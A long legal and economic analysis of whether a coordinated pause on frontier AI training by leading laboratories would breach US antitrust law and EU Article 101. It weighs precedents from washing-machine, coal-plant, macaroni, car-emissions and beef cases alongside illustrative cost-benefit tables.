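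*Wouters* may also not cover a few companies acting for themselves. The Court said that it applies "in particular" to professional and sporting associations, which does not exclude others. But the laboratories would be regulating competition among themselves rather than a profession, as the Dutch Bar was. Setting up an association to run the halt would not change that, since the Irish processors had formed a society too.

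A halt that binds every leading developer and stops all frontier training would reduce the danger most, but a court would also be most likely to treat it as a restriction by object, to which *Wouters* does not apply. The laboratories would then need an exemption, one condition of which is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. In 2006 the Irish High Court found that the beef processors had not shown this, although it ruled for them on everything else.

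## Can safety benefits to outsiders exempt a halt under European law?

Laboratories would have a better claim to an exemption than the beef processors had, because their agreement could aim to prevent a catastrophe rather than just repair an industry. But they would have to prove all four conditions of Article 101(3), and a huge benefit under one would not make up for failing another.

Developers would also sign a halt agreement at their own risk. Until 2004, firms could notify an agreement to the European Commission and wait for a formal exemption. Now they must assess for themselves whether it qualifies. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), a study of fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI developers, puts the maximum fine at 10% of worldwide turnover, which is $5 billion for a company with annual sales of $50 billion. The Commission offers informal guidance on novel questions about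 sustainability agreements.

The chapter on sustainability agreements in the European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines is the nearest thing to official guidance on a halt. The Commission wrote it mainly with pollution, climate change and working conditions in mind. But its list of sustainability objectives is open-ended, and its definition mentions the needs of future generations, so a laboratory could argue that preventing a catastrophe is one. The exemption does not depend on whether the halt's aim counts as a sustainability objective. The Guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission is likely to reason about harm to outsiders.

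They also give the laboratories a small chance of avoiding the need for an exemption. If firms can substantiate that their agreement mainly pursues a sustainability objective, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the Commission will examine its effects. It will not do so if the objective disguises a limit on output or innovation. An agreement not to train better models comes very close to that description, so the laboratories should expect to need the exemption.

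### A benefit that nothing milder would achieve

The first condition is that the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. The Commission reads this condition broadly and accepts higher quality and less polluting production as benefits. A safer way of developing AI might therefore qualify, although an agreement to stop developing better models seems to work against technical progress.

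The firms must explain exactly how the benefit comes about and estimate its size. For a halt, they must say what the laboratories will do with the time. If researchers use six months to find and fix a weakness in their safeguards, later models will be safer than they would otherwise have been. If they only wait, the benefit is that the same model, with the same risk, arrives six months later.

The Commission considers necessity next, although the treaty lists it third. The firms must show that the agreement, and each restriction in it, is reasonably necessary for the benefit and that no practicable alternative would restrict competition less. The Commission generally expects each firm to decide for itself how to pursue such benefits, because customers who value them will reward the firm. It makes an exception where the first firm to act would be worse off for doing so. This applies to a laboratory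 that pauses alone, since the outsiders it protects mostly cannot reward it.

That is a good argument for some kind of agreement, but an authority would still ask why the laboratories could not agree on something less restrictive than a halt, such as joint safety research or common tests before release. It would also ask why the halt had to last six months rather than three.

The EU's AI Act complicates the argument because it already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In the Commission's view, firms do not need an agreement to comply with a duty that the law places on each of them individually. They may still need one to reach a substantially higher standard than the law requires. The laboratories would therefore have to explain how the halt would go beyond what the AI Act already requires.

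### The washing machines

In 1997 CECED, the European association of appliance makers, notified the Commission of an agreement to stop making and importing inefficient washing machines. EU labels graded the machines from A to G. The members agreed to drop most machines in categories E, F and G after 1997 and most in category D after 1999. According to the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), these makers held about 90% of the market, and new members later raised that to 95%. The plan eliminated 1,718 of the 2,730 models made in 1995, although those categories made up only 10% to 11% of the machines sold in 1997. (The decision probably dates from January 2000, the date that EESC (2004) gives, because it cites a regulation of June 1999.)

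The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by object. The makers had competed across the whole range, and now each could be sure that no other member would undercut it with a cheap, inefficient machine. Bringing a machine up to category C would raise its production cost by between €6.30 and €60, and €60 was 11.5% of the average selling price.

The Commission nevertheless exempted the agreement until it expired at the end of 2001. CECED expected the agreement to save 7.5 terawatt-hours of electricity a year once households had replaced their old machines, about a fifth of the estimated 38 terawatt-hours that washing machines in the EU had used in 1995. According to vLex, the Commission especially valued the resulting fall in pollution from power stations. The Commission reasoned that these benefits to society would have given consumers a fair share even if individual buyers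 had gained nothing. It later closed its files on similar agreements for dishwashers and water heaters because, according to European Sources Online, it found that the energy savings and environmental benefits outweighed the restrictions.

If the Commission's reasoning in CECED still held in full, a laboratory could count the benefits to everyone a halt protects. But the buyers of washing machines themselves gained from lower electricity bills, so the Commission did not need to rely on benefits to outsiders. The makers also replaced their worst machines with better ones, and the agreement did not directly reduce the number they could sell. A halt would instead keep existing models on sale and hold back better ones. The AI equivalent of CECED would be an agreement to withdraw models that fall below a minimum security standard.

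### The coal plants

In 2013, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) examined a plan much closer to a crisis cartel, at the request of the electricity producers involved. They wanted to close five coal plants from the 1980s early, as part of a national energy accord between employers, unions, environmental groups and government. The plants accounted for about 10% of Dutch generating capacity.

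ACM's calculation, in *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt met betrekking tot de voorgenomen*, covers 2016 to 2021. A model from an energy research institute predicted that the closures would raise the wholesale price of electricity by about 0.9%, costing Dutch users €75 million a year. ACM valued the resulting reductions in pollution at about €30 million a year: about €14 million for nitrogen oxides, €11 million for sulphur dioxide and €4 million for fine dust. This was less than half the cost to users, and ACM concluded that there was not enough basis for an exemption.

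ACM did not issue a formal ruling. But the organizations behind the accord accepted ACM's conditions and looked for alternatives, according to a paper sent to the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer).

The plants would also have emitted 4.7 million tonnes less carbon dioxide a year. ACM left this out because Europe caps total emissions from power stations and lets companies trade their allowances, so another company could have used the allowances that the Dutch producers no longer needed. At €10 a tonne, counting the carbon would have added €47 million to the benefits, enough for them to slightly exceed the cost.

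Some of the danger from AI could similarly move to a developer outside the halt if that developer rents the chips the signatories stop using for training. ACM also counted no benefits after 2021, because it expected the plants to close by then anyway. Laboratories would likewise have to leave out any delay that would have happened without the agreement.

The producers had also pointed to overcapacity and poor profits, as members of crisis cartels usually do. ACM answered that its calculations showed a price increase despite both.

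Critics complained that ACM had ignored most of the benefits. In *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, ACM board member Henk Don replied that benefits to people other than the buyers cannot count. He argued that strict conditions stop producers from choosing a public interest themselves and harming their customers in its name. A government can decide that buyers should pay for a benefit to others, because voters can hold it to account. In *Socony*, Justice Douglas similarly objected to oil companies making national policy. But Don would exempt an agreement that fully compensated the buyers, whereas under *Socony* compensation makes no difference.

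### Whose safety counts?

The Commission's present approach is less generous than its reasoning in CECED. Under the 2023 Guidelines, consumers receive a fair share if the agreement leaves the buyers in the relevant market, taken together, no worse off. Their benefits can be of three kinds:

- **Use.** The product itself is better, as when organically grown vegetables taste better.
- **Concern for others.** Some buyers will pay more for furniture made from sustainably grown wood, although it is no better as furniture.
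- **Collective benefits.** The agreement improves something that buyers share with the rest of society, such as the air, whether or not they care about it when they buy.

A collective benefit counts only to the extent that it reaches the buyers. The firms must define who benefits and show that the buyers belong to that group or substantially overlap with it. They must then show that the buyers' share of the benefit, together with any other benefits to them, outweighs their loss. The Commission gives the example of drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel and also breathe cleaner air. But Europeans who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton benefit little from the saving in water and fertilizer, because they do not live where the cotton grows.

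Laboratories can probably show that the users of their models overlap with the people a halt would protect, since a catastrophe would threaten people who use Claude as much as people who have never tried it. The Commission does warn that a substantial overlap is less likely when a benefit is spread across a large section of society. But the laboratories would find it harder to show that the benefit is large enough, because the users' share of it must fully compensate them for what they lose from the halt.

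The laboratories would therefore want as many users as possible to count as consumers. Businesses and indirect customers qualify, so a hospital that runs its records through a model would count, and perhaps its patients would too. In the Guidelines' hypothetical agreement modelled on CECED, the Commission counts some of the environmental gain because buyers of washing machines make up the overwhelming majority of the population. If AI became as common in homes and workplaces as washing machines, a laboratory could make the same argument.

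Some lawyers had hoped the Commission would give more weight to benefits outside the relevant market. *The New Sustainability Chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2023) said such benefits play "a very minor role" and compared the Commission's approach unfavourably with Austria's. A PYMNTS column (2023) called the treatment of collective benefits unclear and the burden of proof heavy.

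In June 2023, Czapracka, Harjula and colleagues noted in *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation Antitrust Rules* that the British and Dutch authorities took a broader view of benefits. The Dutch authority, ACM, had become much more flexible since the coal case. Its draft guidelines of 2020 and 2021 would have counted benefits to society as a whole for some agreements that reduce environmental damage. The Commission's text made that position awkward, and Conventus Law reported that ACM responded by announcing changes to its draft. In October 2023 ACM replaced the draft with a policy rule closer to the Commission's approach, but kept some discretion not to pursue environmental agreements.

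The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its Green Agreements Guidance in the same month. For agreements that combat climate change, the CMA counts the whole benefit to all UK consumers, whether or not they buy the product. This exception would not help a laboratory seeking the same treatment for catastrophic risk, because it covers only climate change, and even other environmental agreements fall under the ordinary test. The guidance also has no force in the EU.

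If climate change qualifies for this exception, an AI catastrophe seems to qualify in principle too, since in both cases most victims have no say in the purchase. The practical difference is that governments have adopted climate targets and published estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon, but none has published an estimate for a training run.

### Pricing a halt

Suppose a halt costs users $10 billion in higher prices and delayed improvements. It also reduces the chance of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage from 0.4% to 0.2%. The expected gain is 0.2% of $10 trillion, or $20 billion. If users are 15% of the people protected and everyone is equally exposed, the users' share is $3 billion.

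If benefits to everyone count, the halt passes this condition, because the $20 billion benefit exceeds the $10 billion cost. If only benefits to users count, it fails, because the benefit is $7 billion less than the cost. The table keeps the cost at $10 billion and varies the reduction in risk.

| Reduction in the chance of the accident | Expected gain to everyone | Users' share (15%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
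| 0.05 percentage points | $5 billion | $0.75 billion | Fails in either case |
| 0.2 percentage points | $20 billion | $3 billion | Passes only if everyone counts |
| 0.7 percentage points | $70 billion | $10.5 billion | Passes in either case |

The halt breaks even for society as a whole at 0.1 percentage points and for users at about 0.67. Between those figures, European law as the Commission interprets it would prohibit a halt that does more good than harm.

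The laboratories could try to make up the missing $7 billion by counting indirect customers as users. If this raised the users' proportion from 15% to 60%, their share would be $12 billion. But indirect customers might also have losses, which the laboratories would have to add to the $10 billion.

They could also rely on users' concern for other people. If 500 million users would each pay an average of $14 to protect everyone else, that adds up to the $7 billion. The Commission accepts surveys as evidence of what customers are willing to pay, but it knows that what people say they would buy often differs from what they do buy. It also warns firms against projecting their own preferences onto customers, a mistake that laboratory founders who have worried about AI for years might easily make.

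### Proving a small probability

The whole example depends on the reduction of 0.2 percentage points, which nobody could observe. A halt that ended without an accident would prove very little, because 996 cases out of 1,000 would have had no accident even without the halt.

The laboratories would have to combine separate estimates to get the chance that a halt prevents the accident. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the next generation of models could cause the accident, a 10% chance that such a model would cause it if nobody halted, and a 50% chance that work done during the halt would prevent it. Multiplying these gives 0.2%. If each estimate is twice as high as it should be, the true figure is one-eighth as large, or 0.025%. The gain to everyone then falls from $20 billion to $2.5 billion, and the halt would not qualify for an exemption even if benefits to outsiders count.

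The evidence for the three estimates also varies widely in quality. Tests can show fairly well whether a model can break into a computer network. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face give some idea of what AI agents do when safeguards fail. There is much less evidence on how far six months of research would reduce the danger, which is the estimate that would most interest an authority assessing a halt.

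A competition authority will not reject the figure merely because it is a probability. ACM's price for fine dust reflected average effects on health and life expectancy, although nobody could have named the people who would live longer because the plants closed. But researchers can compare large numbers of people who have breathed more or less polluted air, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

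The Commission wants benefits to be "objective, concrete and verifiable", and it gives particular value to reports from public authorities and recognized academic organizations. An estimate that a government institute published before the halt would therefore help the laboratories more than a forecast their own lawyers commissioned. If the benefits cannot be calculated from the data, the Commission will consider other evidence of a clearly identifiable benefit to consumers in the market, provided that the benefit is more than marginal. It admits that it has little experience of measuring collective benefits.

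Even a respected institute might put the reduction anywhere between 0.02 and 1 percentage point, in which case the expected gain to everyone would lie between $2 billion and $100 billion. The producers in the coal case disputed ACM's assumptions, and ACM replied that uncertainty could not count in their favour because they had to prove their case. If a court took the same approach to a halt, the laboratories would need the lower end of the expected gain to exceed the cost.

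This rule is hard to meet for rare disasters, because good evidence may be available only after one has happened. A laboratory could fairly ask the court to use the average of the range of estimates, as an insurer would. But companies that choose the experts can easily manipulate an average of uncertain estimates, and a mistake would harm customers who had no part in the agreement.

### When every leading developer stops

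The last condition is that the agreement must not let the laboratories eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The Commission requires some competition to remain "regardless of the extent of the benefits", so even a proven gain to users of $100 billion would not make up for failing this condition.

This is awkward because a halt reduces danger most when every leading developer joins. The Commission recognizes the same problem with washing machines: if only two of ten makers gave up their polluting models, customers could buy them from the other eight. Similarly, if only two of ten leading developers halted, customers and some of the danger would move to the other eight. But if all ten halted, no leading developer would be left to offer a better model.

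An agreement can cover a whole industry and still qualify for an exemption if the firms continue to compete vigorously on at least one important aspect of the product. The appliance makers in the Commission's example could still compete on price and innovation. During a halt, laboratories could compete on price, speed, reliability and the applications they built around existing models. The sharp price cuts of 2026 suggest that price matters in this market.

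A regulator could reply that customers choose between laboratories mainly by the quality of their newest models, as Anthropic's sales suggest, and that a halt might also weaken price competition. The Commission tolerates a limited period without competition if it has no effect on how competition develops afterwards. The laboratories would then have to show that the halt did not lock in the leader's advantage or force a weaker rival to stop competing.

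This condition would be easier to meet if open-model developers stayed outside the halt, because customers would have an alternative. But if those developers' models were good enough to compete seriously with the laboratories, they might soon be capable of causing the same accident, and the laboratories would find it harder to prove that the halt made anyone safer.

A six-month stop by every leading developer would therefore probably fail the condition that users receive a fair share of the benefits, and could well also fail the condition that the agreement not eliminate competition. An agreement to hold back only models that fail a published safety test would have a better chance here too, because users would lose less.

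## Does it matter that a halt limits training and not sales?

A laboratory's lawyer could argue that a halt differs from a crisis cartel because customers could keep using every model they use today. Members of a crisis cartel limit what they sell, while the laboratories would limit only the work they do before they have a new model to sell. If training is an input, as limestone is for a cement maker, a halt may not limit output at all, and a court would have less reason to condemn it without proof of harm.

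### The case for calling training an input

Cement makers who agreed to use less limestone would also make less cement, so it would make no difference to a court that their agreement mentioned only limestone. A halt on training need not reduce sales in the same way, because a laboratory trains a model once and can then run it for as many customers as its chips can handle.

A halt on training might even increase the supply of AI services. Suppose a laboratory has 1 million chips, of which 600,000 train new models and 400,000 serve customers. During a halt, it keeps 300,000 of the training chips for safety research and moves the other 300,000 to customers, which raises its capacity to serve them by 75%. It would have good reason to do this, since it would be paying for many of the chips anyway. Customers who had been running into usage limits would get more, perhaps at a lower price. The cement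 makers' cap, by contrast, reduced supply and raised the price.

The halt would also not fix prices, set sales quotas or divide up customers. Any laboratory could undercut the others the day after signing. American judges generally reserve the per se rule for agreements whose effects they know from long experience, and most of those agreements make existing goods scarcer or more expensive.

The argument depends on chips being what customers lack. If customers mainly want a better model, more capacity to run the old one won't help them much.

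### Why quality and pace may count as output

Suppose the four cement makers keep their kilns running but agree not to develop a stronger cement that would let builders use 10% less. At the old price of €40 a tonne, builders keep buying 2.4 million tonnes a year instead of the 2.16 million they would have needed, and spend an extra €9.6 million. The firms have fixed no price, and they sell more cement than they would have without the agreement. A court that measured output in tonnes would wrongly conclude that the agreement had benefited builders.

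Training is how a laboratory makes its next model, so an agreement about training determines what customers can choose from later. Holland & Knight define an output restriction as an agreement to limit "the quantity, quality or pace of production", and think a court could classify a pacing agreement as one. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and former Justice Department official, has raised the related problem of agreements not to improve quality. Such an agreement can deprive customers of improvements that competition would have brought, even if each company remains free to set its own prices. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reported in September that American competition specialists feared a collective slowdown could be an illegal agreement.

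Pace also matters in the EU's rules on joint research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2023 regulation that includes "a quicker launch" of new products among the reasons consumers usually gain when firms do research together. He lists an agreed pause, joint testing and shared computing power as useful forms of safety cooperation, and of these only the pause is a promise to launch later.

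The economic reply to the input argument is therefore strong. It is less clear whether it holds in law, and the best evidence on that comes from agreements about ingredients and technology.

### Half durum, half something else

The best macaroni is made entirely from durum, a hard wheat that costs more than other kinds. In 1961 a drought threatened the American durum crop while European buyers were already taking large amounts of it. The National Macaroni Manufacturers Association, whose 84 active members made 70% of the macaroni sold in the United States, asked the Secretary of Agriculture to curb exports. He refused because curbing them would have discriminated against durum growers.

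In August the association met with growers and millers. According to the Seventh Circuit's opinion in *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1965), one miller set out three choices. If manufacturers all kept using pure durum, they would pay "astronomical prices". If they stopped using it, they would lose customers. A blend of half durum and half other wheat would give them the best product available and keep the price of durum steadier. The manufacturers then met on their own and resolved that from 1 September millers should offer the blend and manufacturers should use it.

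Domestic use of durum fell from about 23 million bushels to 14 million in a year. Exporters bought 16 million bushels, and another 5 million were left at the end, so durum was available to anyone willing to pay.

The manufacturers said they had responded reasonably to a shortage and had only suggested the blend. The FTC found that they had agreed on it to reduce their total demand to the available supply, which held down the price of durum. The Seventh Circuit upheld that finding and called the agreement illegal per se. It cited *Socony*, where the companies had also influenced a price through their purchases.

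An agreement can be illegal even if it leaves sales and selling prices alone. The manufacturers had fixed only a recipe and kept selling macaroni, but the court condemned the recipe because of its effect on the price of wheat. A training halt does not aim to influence the price of an input. The FTC's complaint had also alleged a loss of quality competition, but the final order banned agreements on ingredients only where their purpose was "fixing or manipulating the price of such ingredients". The judges added that the FTC had not outlawed all product standards or all attempts to cope with scarcity.

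For a laboratory, the equivalents of durum are chips, electricity and researchers. If the leading laboratories stopped training together, they might also stop outbidding one another for these. This would be less of a concern for chips if the laboratories used the idle ones to serve customers, because they would need about as many as before, but they might still need fewer training specialists. If internal papers showed that the laboratories expected cheaper chips or lower salaries during the halt, a plaintiff could argue that the macaroni ruling applied directly. Without such evidence, the ruling does not settle whether an agreement to hold quality down is illegal per se when its members are not trying to influence any price.

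### Smog and the 1969 settlement

The Justice Department once treated an agreement to delay technology as a violation in itself. Car exhaust caused about 60% of American air pollution in the 1960s, according to Time's *Autos*. The government had encouraged carmakers to develop cleaner technology together, but in 1969 it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of cooperating since 1953 to hold that technology back.

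In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970), the government alleged a conspiracy under Section 1 to eliminate competition in researching, developing, making and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them. The government did not need to allege that the companies had fixed car prices or sold fewer cars.

The two sides negotiated for eight months, and the judge approved a consent decree (a settlement that a court can enforce) in October 1969. According to a summary published with the same court's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981), the decree stopped the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) replaced the decree, and its wording is more useful for comparison.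 It prohibited conspiring to "prevent, restrain or limit the development" of pollution controls and agreeing to delay their installation, but still allowed lawful joint research. The prohibition would describe a halt quite well if "frontier models" replaced "pollution controls".

The settlement is a weak precedent, however. No court heard evidence about the alleged conspiracy, and the companies admitted nothing. A grand jury had investigated them for eighteen months and disbanded without indicting anyone. Several states and cities tried to intervene to get a judgment or an admission that would help them claim triple damages, but the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California denied their requests. So the case shows how the Justice Department read Section 1 in 1969, but not whether a court would have agreed or which test it would have used.

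Private plaintiffs later sued anyway, in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, relying on a 1955 agreement to share patents and on acts of delay that the court called "somewhat undefined". They conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. Plaintiffs challenging a halt would start from a better position, because the laboratories would have written the length of the delay, or at least the conditions for ending it, into their contract.

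### A tank for 10,000 kilometres

Europe has a much clearer authority in Article 101(1)(b), which lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" as examples of anticompetitive agreements. A halt would deliberately limit technical development, and it would also limit investment because the laboratories would spend less on training. Showing that training is an input therefore helps little under European law, because the treaty treats limits on some inputs the same way as limits on production.

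The European Commission first punished a cartel on technical development alone on 8 July 2021, in a case about diesel cars. Carmakers can remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue, which the car carries in a separate tank. Using more AdBlue can make the exhaust cleaner, but then the driver has to refill the tank more often or the car needs a bigger one.

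In June 2009 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed to use small tanks of exhaust-cleaning fluid that would last 10,000 kilometres. For most carmakers that meant 8 to 10 litres, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish text of the decision's official summary. These figures imply an average dose of 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres. Doubling the lower dose to 1.6 litres would have emptied an 8-litre tank after 5,000 kilometres. By agreeing on tank size and range, the companies largely determined how thoroughly their cars would clean the exhaust. They also signalled to one another that they would not try to do better than the law required.

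The agreement had little visible effect. The companies kept fitting tanks much larger than those they had discussed, and in October 2014 they accepted that they would never agree on a common size. This was no defence, because a restriction by object is illegal even if nobody carries it out, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory?* explains.

The European Commission's decision on diesel cars comes close to rebutting the whole argument that limiting an input, such as training, is different from limiting sales. According to the official summary, the case concerned only technical matters and involved no coordination of prices, costs or quantities. The companies kept competing to sell diesel cars, and the Commission still found a restriction by object.

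EACCNY's *Antitrust*, a reprint of the press release, reports fines of €502.4 million for Volkswagen and €372.8 million for BMW. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The Commission calculated each fine by taking 16% of the company's 2013 sales of the diesel cars in question, multiplying it by the 5.27 years the infringement had lasted, and adding another 16% of those sales as a deterrent. Before reductions, the total was about one year of those sales.

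One of the Commission's reductions cut all three carmakers' fines by 20% because the legal theory was new. BMW complained that the Commission had entered "uncharted legal territory" and should have cut more. The Commission thought 20% was enough because the treaty expressly prohibits limits on technical development. Laboratories would be unlikely to get the same reduction now that the carmakers' case is well known.

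All three companies settled and admitted the infringement, so the Commission did not have to defend its theory before EU judges. A laboratory could still argue that judges would want more evidence of likely harm than the Commission did, especially after *Cartes Bancaires*.

The Commission also sent the carmakers a letter on which of their other joint projects it would leave alone. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) gives reasons for each:

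- They could develop dosing software together, because each company would still program it separately for its own cars.
- They could concentrate their joint work on liquid systems, because each remained free to develop other kinds and sell them.
- They could write common minimum requirements for parts, because each could still demand more.
- They could standardize the neck of the AdBlue tank, because drivers could then use any bottle or pump, and the neck did not seem to make the cleaning any less effective.

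In the first three cases, the companies shared some work or a minimum standard, and each kept the right to do better. A halt would suspend that right, at least for more capable models.

### Holding back the danger instead of the protection

An obvious objection to comparing laboratories with these carmakers is that the American and German companies were accused of holding back something that protects outsiders, while the laboratories would hold back something that threatens them. An engine that emits fewer nitrogen oxides means better air for everyone nearby, including people who own no car.

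This is a large moral difference, and it would probably affect how eager an enforcer was to bring a case. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said prosecuting the carmakers served the EU's environmental goals. Nobody could say that prosecuting a halt served safety.

The legal theory, however, did not depend on the pollution. The European Commission wrote that the conduct could limit technical development and "customer choice". It did not determine whether the cars met emission standards or went beyond them. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports that Vestager also described the harm as one to consumers, who lost the chance to buy cars that polluted less. If the same companies had agreed not to build faster cars in order to protect pedestrians, customers who wanted a faster car would have lost that choice, and point (b) would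 have applied just as easily. Pedestrian safety would have become relevant only when the companies asked for an exemption.

The Commission found an infringement even though it acknowledged that the smaller tanks in the carmakers' plan make a car lighter, which reduces its fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions.

The contrast with the German carmakers, who agreed not to compete on how well they cleaned exhaust, is also imperfect, because a halt would hold back some protections along with the danger. A model that is better at finding flaws in software can help an attacker break in, but it can also help a hospital repair the flaw before anyone uses it. Newer models may resist manipulation better than the ones they replace. To the extent that a halt held back these protections, the laboratories would be doing what the carmakers did. They could reduce the problem by letting each laboratory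 keep improving safeguards and releasing them for existing models, so that, unlike the carmakers, they would still compete over safety.

### Seven points late

A plaintiff who has to prove harm would need to show how much customers lose when better models arrive late. Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines results from many tests into one score for each model. In its September 2026 figures, the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. A six-month halt would therefore delay a gain of about 7 points, if the laboratories made up none of the lost progress later.

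The companies might make up some of the lost progress, since researchers could keep looking for better methods while training was paused. The table measures the gain from the day the halt starts and assumes, for simplicity, that each advance reaches customers immediately. In the last column, progress after the halt is 21 points a year instead of 14.

| Months from the start | No halt | Halt, nothing caught up | Halt, then faster progress |
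|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 14 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 18 | 21 | 14 | 21 |

If progress does not speed up after the halt, customers remain 7 points behind where they would have been, and every later improvement reaches them six months late. If it does speed up, the gap closes a year after the halt ends. An economist for the plaintiff would presumably prefer the middle column, and one for the laboratories the last.

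Neither column measures the consumers' loss, because an index point has no fixed value in money. Suppose 100 million people use the models, and the missing 7 points would have been worth $15 a month to each of them beyond what they pay. A six-month delay then costs them $9 billion. Now suppose 95 million of them only want help with letters and would notice no difference, while the other 5 million are programmers and scientists who would each gain $60 a month. The same delay then costs $1.8 billion.

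The index also leaves out price. If chips moved from training made the old models $2 a month cheaper for all 100 million customers, those customers would save $1.2 billion over six months. That would offset two-thirds of the loss in the second case but very little of it in the first. A higher score may also reflect skills that make a model more dangerous to people who don't use it, and the index does not subtract that harm. A court could use Epoch's figures as evidence that the halt caused a delay and of roughly how long the delay lasted. To measure the harm, it would need evidence of what customers paid for earlier upgrades, how fast they switched, and what they could do with the new model that they couldn't do with the old one.

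### What the argument changes

In the United States, the argument that a halt limits an input and not sales could move it from per se illegality to the rule of reason. The macaroni ruling depended on the price of wheat, and the carmakers' settlement decided no legal question, so neither requires a judge to treat a limit on innovation as illegal per se. A cautious judge could say that courts have too little experience with such agreements and apply the rule of reason. But if the judge accepts Holland & Knight's broad definition of output, an agreement by every leading laboratory not to make a better model is about as plain a limit on output as one could draft. This is probably the laboratories' best argument for avoiding the per se rule, but I would not put its chance of success much above even.

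If the argument succeeds, the plaintiff must prove harm under the rule of reason. That would take work but should be possible, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models. The laboratories could respond with evidence that customers got more use out of existing models at lower prices during the halt.

In the European Union, limiting training rather than sales does not take a halt outside Article 101(1), just as the Irish beef processors gained nothing by limiting capacity rather than sales. Since the 2021 decision, the Commission would very likely call a halt by all the leading laboratories a restriction by object, so it would not have to prove harm. Extra supply of existing models would matter mainly when the laboratories asked for an exemption, because it reduces the loss they must make up to users. In the earlier example, a halt left users $7 billion worse off. If the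 chips freed from training saved them $3 billion, they would still be $4 billion worse off.

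## Does it matter that a halt is temporary?

The fact that a halt is temporary, which its defenders stress, does little to distinguish it from a crisis cartel, although laboratories could reduce their users' losses by ending it sooner. The cement makers meant their cap to last only until construction recovered, and the macaroni manufacturers changed their recipe because of a single drought. Demand for cement may also recover whatever the cement makers do, whereas a dangerous model does not become safe just because six months have passed. If researchers haven't solved the problem by then, the laboratories will have as good a reason to halt as at the start.

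### Short-lived agreements in court

In the autumn of 2001, French consumers were avoiding beef because of mad cow disease. On 24 October, according to the European Commission's decision on the case, four farmers' federations and two slaughterers' federations signed an agreement that set minimum prices for some categories of cattle and suspended beef imports. The Commission warned them in November, but the conduct continued until January 2002, according to eFeedLink's *EU court reduces fines on French beef industry associations* (2006). ACM's *The French beef case* describes how the federations secretly kept to the terms after the written agreement.

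The episode lasted less than three months. The federations argued that the agreement was temporary and aimed only at the price farmers received. The Commission still fined them €16.68 million in April 2003. The EU's lower court largely upheld the decision but reduced the fines under appeal from €15.96 million to €11.97 million, according to the European Court of Justice's press release *The Court of First Instance Confirms, in Essence, the Decision* (2006). The Court of Justice later dismissed the last appeal.

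American law has been just as strict with short agreements. The trial lawyers' boycott in Washington lasted about two weeks, and the Supreme Court still applied the per se rule. The Irish beef processors' time limits of two and five years did not help them either. Even the Commission's more lenient decisions, on synthetic fibres and bricks, favoured lasting capacity cuts over temporary ones.

### Why duration does not change the category

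Under footnote 59 of *Socony*, a price-fixing conspiracy is illegal as soon as its members agree, so its illegality cannot depend on how long it lasts. European law treats restrictions by object the same way, which is why the German carmakers infringed Article 101 even though they never settled on a common tank size.

Courts also have a practical reason not to excuse agreements just because they are short. If courts excused every agreement of three months or less, the cement makers could sign eight in a row and hold up the price for two years. To stop them, a judge would have to decide at each renewal whether the slump still justified the cap, and Justice Douglas refused to give judges that kind of task.

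### Where duration counts

Duration matters much more once a court examines how the halt affects customers. In the earlier example, a six-month halt held back 7 index points of progress, and faster progress closed the gap over the following year. Customers were behind for 18 months, by an average of 3.5 points. A three-month halt would leave them behind for nine months, by an average of 1.75 points. Halving the halt therefore reduces the harm by three-quarters if the laboratories catch up, but only by half if they never do.

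A plaintiff under the rule of reason must first show substantial harm, which would be difficult to do if the joint delay lasted only 14 days. With a longer halt, the argument would be about whether its length was necessary. The plaintiff could propose a shorter halt as the less restrictive alternative, and a European authority could ask whether every month was indispensable.

Suppose again that a six-month halt costs users $10 billion, and that without a halt there is a 0.4% chance of an accident costing $10 trillion. The expected damage is $40 billion, and the halt reduces it in proportion to the chance that researchers find a fix. They probably make the easiest discoveries early, so the table assumes that their chance of finding a fix rises more slowly as the halt gets longer. It also assumes that the cost to users grows as in the previous calculation, where the laboratories catch up.

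| Length of halt | Chance of a fix | Expected gain to everyone | Users' share (15%) | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 30% | $12 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 4 months | 45% | $18 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 6 months | 50% | $20 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion |

If everyone's safety counts, all three halts do more good than harm, but the last two months of the longest halt add $2 billion in safety benefits at a cost of $5.6 billion. If only the users' share counts, as under the Commission's approach, only the two-month halt passes. So a short halt might satisfy a condition for exemption that a long one fails. The result would reverse if the research needed six months to produce anything, because a two-month halt would then harm users without making anyone safer.

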